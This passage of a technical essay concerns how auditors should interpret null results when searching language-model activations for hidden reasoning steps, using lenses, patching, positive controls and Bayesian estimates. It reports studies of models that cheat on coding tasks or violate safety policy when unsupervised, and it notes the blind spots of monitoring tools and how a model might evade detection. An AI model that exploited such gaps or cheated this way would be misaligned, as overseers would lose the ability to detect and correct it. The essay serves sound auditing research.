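| finding an answer in a given passage | translation and summarisation |
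| classifying sentiment | completing analogies |
| judging whether a sentence is grammatical | decoding a Caesar cipher |
| picking the odd one out | writing sonnets and answering trivia |

On the badly affected tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5's normal level. Performance on grade-school maths dropped much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This is expected if writing a step down reduces the need to hold it internally.

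The intact scores in the left-hand column make it unlikely that the ablation simply broke the model. But translation and summarisation also suffered, so a fall in accuracy isn't specific to hidden steps between two facts. In ordinary text, the ablation also disrupted predictions that depended on the overall context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. If an auditor ablates the J-space and the model stops answering "8", the ablation may have removed either the intermediate step "spider" or the model's understanding of what the question is about.

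An unchanged answer doesn't rule out a hidden step either. The step might not be among the ten strongest directions, or the model might use it in a form outside the J-space, as it does with line lengths.

### Which of these tests need a decoder

The interventions differ in how much they depend on a tool that might already have missed the step:

| Intervention | How the researcher chooses what to change | Decoder needed? |
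|---|---|---|
| Copying a whole activation from the bee prompt | by position and layer | no |
| Transplanting all the dots | by position | no |
| Transplanting 12 dots | positions picked with the logit lens | for the positions only |
| Swapping the bridge entity | J-lens directions for two named words | yes |
| Removing the strongest J-space directions | J-lens directions, with no word named | yes |

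After a null result from the J-lens, the tests in the first two rows are therefore the most independent checks. They are less precise, because a whole activation may encode the question, the clue and the answer along with the bridge entity.

### How a patch can miss a step

Interventions also produce false negatives. Two routes that run in parallel can each hide the other's importance. A backup route is harder to anticipate because it stays idle until something disturbs the main one. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that later components of a language model can take over when a researcher deletes an earlier one. They add that backups might also respond when a value changes rather than disappears. If deleting "spider" causes a later layer to look it up again, the output stays 8 and the "spider" step seems not to have mattered.

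Another cause is patching in the wrong place. Once "is" has read the spider from "webs", changing the activation at "webs" no longer affects the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, discuss this problem for reasoning that a model writes down. They replaced the activations at the written reasoning with ones from a run without it, and measured the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. They did the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. Apart from some safeguards against very small numbers, their index for each layer is

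index = (fall from reasoning positions − fall from random positions) / (sum of the two falls)

with negative values set to zero. If the falls are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An index near zero might mean that the model ignores its written reasoning. But Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that it could also mean that the model read the reasoning in an earlier layer and copied what it needed to other positions.

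One of the models tested, Qwen3-4B, had an average index of zero at every layer. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the zeros in the lowest layers, where the information has had little chance to spread. But even those zeros don't prove that the model didn't use its reasoning, because the index is also zero whenever patching random positions does as much damage as patching the targeted positions.

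A model may also keep the same information in several places. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, judging a film review. The donor and the target differed in two words, an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

A partial effect can look like no effect if the researcher records only the model's top answer. Suppose the model represents the spider at both "webs" and "is", and scores 8 four points above 6. If replacing the spider with a bee at each position shifts the scores three points towards 6, either patch alone leaves 8 ahead by one point, but patching both puts 6 ahead by two. It is therefore better to record the change in scores and to patch positions together as well as separately. Brauer and colleagues in effect recorded this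 change by tracking ranks.

Patching every position in a layer can't show whether the model represented an intermediate step. The later layers receive nothing from the target prompt, so the output has to be the donor's. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for prompts of equal length. In the bee design, the output would always be 4, whether or not the model ever represented a bee. As a compromise, they patch each region of the prompt alone and then together with one other region, and use the larger effect.

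### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to copy by adjusting a direction, or a small set of directions, until copying that part changes the model's answer in the desired way. The method needs no lens and could find a step that isn't stored as a word. But it may also find a direction that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

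Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with simple algebra. Copying only the direction v from the donor gives

h_new = h_target + (p_donor − p_target) v

where p is the amount of v in each activation. Suppose the spider and bee prompts differ by 4 along a direction D that no later part of the model reads. They don't differ along another direction, E, but increasing E would make the model say "6". Copying the whole activation changes D by 4 and E by 0, so the answer stays 8.

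Now let v point halfway between them, v = (D + E)/√2. The prompts differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (D + E)/√2 = 2D + 2E

The patch has increased E by 2, although E was the same in both prompts. It has used a difference that doesn't matter to activate a dormant pathway. If the answer changes to 6, the researcher could wrongly conclude that they have found where the model stores the animal.

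Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in real models, including one in a task where the model has to work out which of two named people is receiving something. According to figures Tanyel and Ayvaz take from that work, copying a learned direction in one component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole component increased it by only 8%.

Such a result could also mean that the component contains two directions that both matter but normally cancel out, in which case the whole-component patch would be misleading. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely as a general explanation, since it would require cancelling pairs in a great many parts of the model. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported as a real part of the computation, and they argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone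 to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how often these illusions occur and what to call them. The algebra still shows that intervening on a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

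More generally, interventions shift models into states that no ordinary prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common methods, including DAS. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate hidden pathways that happen to give the expected answer. Stronger interventions may be riskier, and Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiplied feature values by up to 15.

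To test whether these false successes are detectable, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. By turning the pathways off and repeating an intervention, they could tell whether its success had depended on them.

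On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of how far the patched activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying false successes, which tended to be closer to natural activations than real successes were. Liu and Chen's test of the later layers worked better. They restricted each unit there to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when individual units left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

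Training the DAS direction made the problem much worse. In a model with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. This result is little help in estimating how common natural pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred DAS from using the main genuine directions. Their check could have missed pathways that keep every unit within its usual range.

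Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing a learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical DAS score was two to three times that of the whole-activation patch, and they attribute most such gaps to a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. They also found 4,630 combinations of layer and prompt region where the whole-activation patch had no clear effect, even when another region was patched with it. DAS had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. So if a learned direction changes the spider answer from 8 to 6 but patching the whole activation leaves it at 8, the learned direction is weak evidence that the model uses the spider there.

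## What an auditor may conclude when nothing is decoded

Suppose an auditor has searched a model's activations on the spider question and found no animal. They would like to conclude that the model reached "8" without working out which animal spins webs. Four premises together make that conclusion probable:

1. If the model had used a step of this kind, the step would have been in a form that the decoder can read.
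2. The search covered the prompts, layers, positions and words where the step would have appeared.
3. The auditor knows how often the decoder finds such steps there.
4. The search found nothing.

The causes of false negatives in the earlier sections each undermine one of these:

| What goes wrong | Example | What the auditor wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps the value in a format without words | a line length stored as a curve | readable form |
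| The information lies in a match between two positions | who comes after Alice in a list | readable form |
| The decoder favours something other than the hidden step | the tuned lens gives "red" and not "Mars" | readable form |
| The step is readable only outside the search | the chain of people that appears only at the last token | coverage |
| The target list lacks the word that appears | an English word on a Chinese prompt | coverage |
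| The signal is weaker than in the cases used for calibration | a faint "spider" behind dozens of irrelevant words | known sensitivity |
| The sensitivity comes from a different model or task | Kimi K2's rate applied to DeepSeek V3 | known sensitivity |
| The reader doesn't recognise what the decoder shows | "phot" for photosynthesis | that the search found nothing |

Memorised shortcuts are not in the table because they leave all four premises intact, and the null result is then correct.

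### Weak points in the premises

The assumption that bridge entities take a readable form has reasonable support, since deleting the strongest word directions nearly eliminated Sonnet 4.5's ability to answer two-hop questions. The same assumption has less support for other kinds of intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues say in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space, so an auditor of a small open model can't assume the Sonnet result applies.

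The J-lens returns a loose collection of words, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell how the model relates them. "The manager is deceiving the auditor" and "the auditor is deceiving the manager" could produce the same list. A search for a relation can therefore fail even when the J-lens shows every concept in that relation.

Coverage includes the choice of prompts. For example, one of the misaligned models in the same paper had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" reached the J-lens's top ten at the start of its response. These words were common in the misaligned model and essentially absent from a clean baseline. On prompts that didn't involve code, they found no such signal in either model.

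An auditor who had tried only general questions would have got a null result. That result might well have been correct for those questions, because the bad behaviour was specific to coding, but it would have been a mistake to extend it to the whole model. Position also affected the signal, which was strongest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and read the activation there, and weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens the model generated on its own.

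### From premises to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the premises into a number. Let q be the probability that the model used a hidden step, as judged before the search. Let s be the sensitivity, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of cases without a step in which the search reports one anyway. After a null result, the probability that there was a step is

P(step | null) = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

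If the model uses a hidden step on 100 of 200 questions, q is 50%. With a sensitivity of 82%, the search misses 18 of those steps. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it correctly finds nothing on 95 of the other 100 questions. The search therefore returns 113 null results, of which 18 (16%) are false negatives.

The same calculation for other sensitivities and starting probabilities, always with 5% false alarms, gives:

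| Sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 2% | 16% | 63% |
| 54% | 5% | 33% | 81% |
| 35% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The 82% and 35% are the rates at which Brauer and colleagues recovered both hidden numbers in DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions, with and without their better judge. With 25 dots of filler and no judge, the first number was among the top two in 80% of examples and the second in 48%. An auditor who needs to find only one of the numbers would therefore have a sensitivity of at least 80% in that condition. The right figure to use depends on whether the auditor counts finding only one number as a failure.

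In the bottom row, sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, so the search is equally likely to find nothing whether or not there is a hidden step. A null result therefore gives the auditor no reason to think a hidden step is more or less likely, however many layers they searched.

The 54% row shows what happens when some steps are unreadable. Suppose that only 60% of steps of this kind take a form the decoder can read, and that the decoder finds 90% of those. The overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which leaves a 33% chance that a step was there when the decoder finds nothing. A decoder that found every readable step would lower this only to 30%. An auditor who forgot about the unreadable steps and used 90% as the sensitivity would report a chance of about 10%. The 60% is invented for the example, and nobody has a good estimate of the real share for the kinds of reasoning auditors worry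 about. This is probably the largest gap in the inference.

### The starting probability and the false alarms

The starting probability, q, should reflect everything the auditor knows apart from the search result. If a model reliably answers questions that combine facts unlikely to appear together in any document, it probably takes the intermediate steps, and q might be 90%. If a decoder with 82% sensitivity then finds nothing, the chance of a hidden step is still 63%, so the decoder probably missed it. If the model keeps giving the same answer when the auditor masks half of the question, q might be 10%, and the same null result lowers it to 2%.

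False alarms matter less for a null result than for a positive one, but auditors can easily underestimate them. A model may activate "spider" and still get "8" from a memorised link, which counts as a false alarm if the question is whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer. Suppose this happens in half of the cases where the model takes the shortcut. Sensitivity is still 82%, but the false-alarm rate is now 50%. Because shortcut cases now produce fewer null results, the chance that the model used the step despite a null result rises from 16% to 26%.

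A looser rank threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the odds that a hidden step is present are even, and loosening the threshold took sensitivity from 82% to 95% and false alarms from 5% to 50%. A null result would then leave only a 9% chance that a step was present, but the chance that a reported step is real would fall from 94% to 66%. An auditor who mainly wants reassurance from null results should therefore prefer a looser threshold than one who wants to use a reported step as evidence against a model.

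### Estimating sensitivity with positive controls

A positive control here is a question on which the auditor knows, without relying on the decoder, that the model used a hidden step. The auditor can estimate the search's sensitivity by running the same search on many such questions.

Perfect performance on the controls does not mean perfect sensitivity. Suppose the search finds the step in all 60 of 60 controls. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would still do this with probability

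0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

If the decoder misses none of 60 controls, the auditor can rule out miss rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of controls. Ten controls without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26% (the approximation is poor for such small numbers), and getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300. If the probability of a hidden step was 50% to begin with, a null result could leave it as high as 5% after 60 controls without a miss, or 21% after ten.

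This arithmetic treats the controls as a random sample of the cases the auditor cares about, which they rarely are. Several common choices make the estimate too high:

- Choosing controls on which the decoder already gave a clear reading guarantees a good score.
- Choosing questions about countries when the audited step is a year or a plan measures an easier task.
- Choosing steps because an intervention on them had a large effect probably favours strong signals over weak ones.
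- Subtracting an average over hundreds of similar prompts gives the controls an advantage that a single suspicious transcript won't have.

The false-alarm rate needs controls as well. Brauer and colleagues' test with token lists from other questions measures how often a judge finds the right value by luck, but not how often a model activates the right word without using it. To measure that, the auditor needs questions on which the model takes a shortcut, and those are hard to identify with confidence.

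A model under pressure to avoid detection could undermine any of the premises, so good results on cooperative controls offer little assurance about such a model.

### Proof of absence and evidence of absence

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical preprint from October 2026, has a result that seems to rule out this whole line of reasoning. It describes any observer by the things it cannot tell apart. In one example, a judge marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. Each answer can come with valid or flawed reasoning, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge sorts them into only ten groups. The judge cannot tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, and longer marking instructions that still cover only the answer won't change that.

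The same applies to a readout of a model's activations. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations for two prompts, and read(h) what the decoder returns. If the readings differ, the activations must differ:

read(h₁) ≠ read(h₂) implies h₁ ≠ h₂

Different readings for two prompts show that the model distinguishes them. If the decoder gives the same reading for two different activations that the model can produce, matching readings leave open whether the model distinguishes the prompts. Matching readings rule out a distinction only if the decoder preserves all the information in the activation it reads, and then only in that activation.

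Practical searches lose a lot of information, and most of the loss may come from how the auditor reads the scores rather than from the lens. Together, the word directions may span the whole residual stream, so the complete list of scores could in principle preserve nearly all the information in it. An auditor who keeps only the top ten words, then reduces those to "animal" or "no animal", discards almost all of that information.

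The auditor couldn't answer the question from a lossless readout either. The readout would differ between almost any two prompts, without showing whether the model used that difference to get "8". Mahran similarly distinguishes telling two inputs apart, which a task may require, from doing the task.

An auditor who can't prove that a hidden step is absent can still have evidence that it is. A search that misses 18% of hidden steps gives the same empty reading for some activations with a spider as for activations without one, so an empty reading can't certify that there was no spider. It still lowers the probability of a spider from 50% to 16%, because empty readings are much more common when no step is there. Mahran treats discrimination as exact, with two states either merged or separate, and leaves noisy and graded discrimination as an open problem. The proof therefore rules out the claim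 "we verified that the model did not represent a spider" but not a probability based on a measured miss rate.

### When another search adds evidence

If one null result leaves a 16% chance of a step, it is tempting to run another search and multiply. With two searches, each with 82% sensitivity and 5% false alarms, the calculation is

0.18² / (0.18² + 0.95²) ≈ 3.5%

This is correct only if the searches miss steps independently and raise false alarms independently. Running the same lens twice on the same activation fails this condition because it returns the same list both times, so the answer stays at 16%. Two different lenses can also fail it if both miss the same steps.

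In the example where 40% of steps are unreadable, a second search with the same blind spot lowers the remaining chance of a hidden step from 33% to only about 31%. Treating the misses as independent would give 19%. More repetitions wouldn't help, because they would miss the same unreadable steps.

Mahran proves a criterion for when another observer adds anything. The new observer has to separate at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing observers can separate. In the marking example, another judge who reads only the final answer adds nothing, but if the new judge reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all 20 solutions apart. The criterion determines whether a new observer can help, but not by how much, and it doesn't account for the benefit of averaging away noise.

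An auditor looking for hidden steps learns more from using different kinds of methods than from repeating similar ones. The J-lens and the logit lens performed almost identically on DeepSeek V3, so null results from both are probably little more evidence there than a null result from one. Copying whole activations between prompts should complement a lens better than a second lens would, because it misses different things.

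An auditor can measure the overlap by running both searches on the same controls. If each search misses the step in 18 of 100 controls and the misses are independent, they should share about three misses. If they share 15 instead, a second null result lowers the remaining chance of a hidden step only from 16% to about 14%.

A search can also detect a chain with several hidden steps by finding any one of them. In the systems of equations that DeepSeek V3 solved, the miss rates for the three hidden values were 18%, 39% and 89%. The probability of missing all three would be about 6% if the misses were independent, and at most 18% however strongly they were correlated. Finding no trace of an entire chain is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one value in it, provided the model would have followed that particular chain.

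### What the researchers behind the decoders claim

Brauer and colleagues are fairly optimistic about auditing unwritten reasoning. They argue that people who worry about it have overlooked how much of it auditors can recover with tools that need little compute, and write that "Opaque is not necessarily the same as unauditable." They limit this claim to tasks that break down into nameable steps.

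The researchers say their method cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions the output matrix ignores, because it reads activations through that matrix, and that a different lens would have the same limit. They add that the method may miss other kinds of content, such as a probability distribution over several options. A capable judge might still be able to infer a goal from related words. The method needs full access to the activations, so outsiders can't check it on closed models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT.

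Gurnee and colleagues see the J-lens as a practical monitoring tool. A reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and the matrix needs computing only once per model, so a developer could run the lens on large numbers of transcripts and flag some for review. But they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that any sophisticated plan must appear there. Their reasons include practised routines that bypass the J-space and concepts with no single-token name. They recommend combining the lens with other methods.

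The two groups disagree less than their tone suggests. Brauer and colleagues mainly discuss what a decoded step can reveal, and Gurnee and colleagues what a null result would fail to rule out. A decoder that recovers most steps on arithmetic questions can be well worth running on every transcript and still be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### A test with models that don't explain themselves

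The evidence so far concerns whether tools can find a particular value, but an auditor usually wants to predict what the model will do. *Pando*, a benchmark from April 2026 (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues), tested whether interpretability tools help with such predictions when a model's own account is missing or false.

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten labelled fields, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging was off and how closely anyone was supervising. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples, so the relevant fields were known to affect the decision.

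A third of the models had learned to explain their true rule, a third had learned no explanation, and a third had learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong fields. This mix guards against a common flaw in such tests, where an interpretability tool can seem useful even though it only reveals a rule the model would have stated if asked.

For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, in most conditions along with the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the remaining 90 inputs. The average accuracy was:

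| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

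When the explanation was true, asking for it worked best. Otherwise, only the two gradient-based methods gave reliable gains, of about three to five points. These methods measure how much each field affects the decision on a given input. Relevance patching is a refined version of this. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement over the ten decisions alone.

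Zhong and colleagues looked into why, using 80 models that decided whether to buy a car. They measured what explained the variation in the scores each tool gave to different fields, such as brand or colour. With the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used the field explained only another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Relevance patching therefore showed what affected the decision much better than the lens, which mostly showed what the input was about.

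An AI agent also ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to look for a better method. It improved accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information.

The benchmark comes with a formula for the most a tool could add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

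gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the tool offers no such information, the gain must be zero. The reverse doesn't hold in practice, because GPT-5.1 isn't the best possible predictor and may fail to use what a tool shows it. Zero gain is therefore a kind of null result too, with a similar ambiguity.

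*Pando* is only indirect evidence about hidden steps. All the field names were in the prompt, so a lens could easily find them whether or not the model used them. The difficulty was telling relevant words from irrelevant ones, rather than recovering a word that wasn't in the prompt. The models were small, the rules were artificial, and the tests didn't include the J-lens, which came out later. The gains from gradients might not carry over to the J-lens, because its averaging removes most of the information about how the model uses a value on a particular prompt.

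The popular tools for reading activations didn't help an auditor predict the model's behaviour, even under favourable conditions, with labelled fields, simple rules and a known answer. A report that such a tool "showed nothing concerning" is weak evidence unless the auditor has also shown that the tool would have detected the relevant kind of problem if it were present.

### Wording a report

Interpretability has no accepted standard for reporting null results, or for auditing experiments in general. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue for developing one. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared.

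Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, including MIAME, the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Their suggested checks include running a method on random models or scrambled labels, testing it on random slices of data, reporting the cases where it failed, and following up correlations with interventions. Most of these guard against seeing structure that isn't there. For null results, the most relevant checks are reporting failures and measuring recall (sensitivity). Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

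Suppose that an auditor's search found the animal in 49 of 60 positive controls and reported one in 3 of 60 questions without a hidden animal. On the audited question, it found nothing. The report could then say the things on the left but not those on the right:

| The evidence allows | The evidence does not allow |
|---|---|
| "No animal name reached the J-lens's top ten at 'webs' or 'is' in layers 20 to 60." | "The model did not think of an animal." |
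| "If a hidden animal was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the model used one is now about 16%." | "We have verified that the model takes a shortcut." |
| "We found no sign of this step on this prompt." | "The model cannot reason about animals without writing it down." |

The 16% has a margin of error. With 60 controls, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 70% to 89%, which would put the remaining chance between about 10% and 24%. This range covers only sampling error in the sensitivity, so the auditor has to discuss in words the possibility that the audited step differs from the controls.

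For someone else to check such a conclusion, the report has to include:

- the exact model version and numerical precision, and the passes searched if the model loops through its layers
- the prompts, the model's answers, and whether it could write anything before answering
- the decoder, how the auditor built it, and the text used to train or average it
- the layers, positions, target words and rank threshold, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing any readings
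- any averaging over prompts, and the instructions given to a human or AI judge
- the number of positive controls, the reason for thinking the model used a hidden step in each, and the number missed
- the number of negative controls and false alarms
- the starting probability, and the assumed share of steps in a readable form
- every other search and intervention the auditor tried, including those that found something

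The last item matters because an auditor who runs 20 searches and reports only those that found nothing can make almost any model appear to have no hidden intermediate steps.
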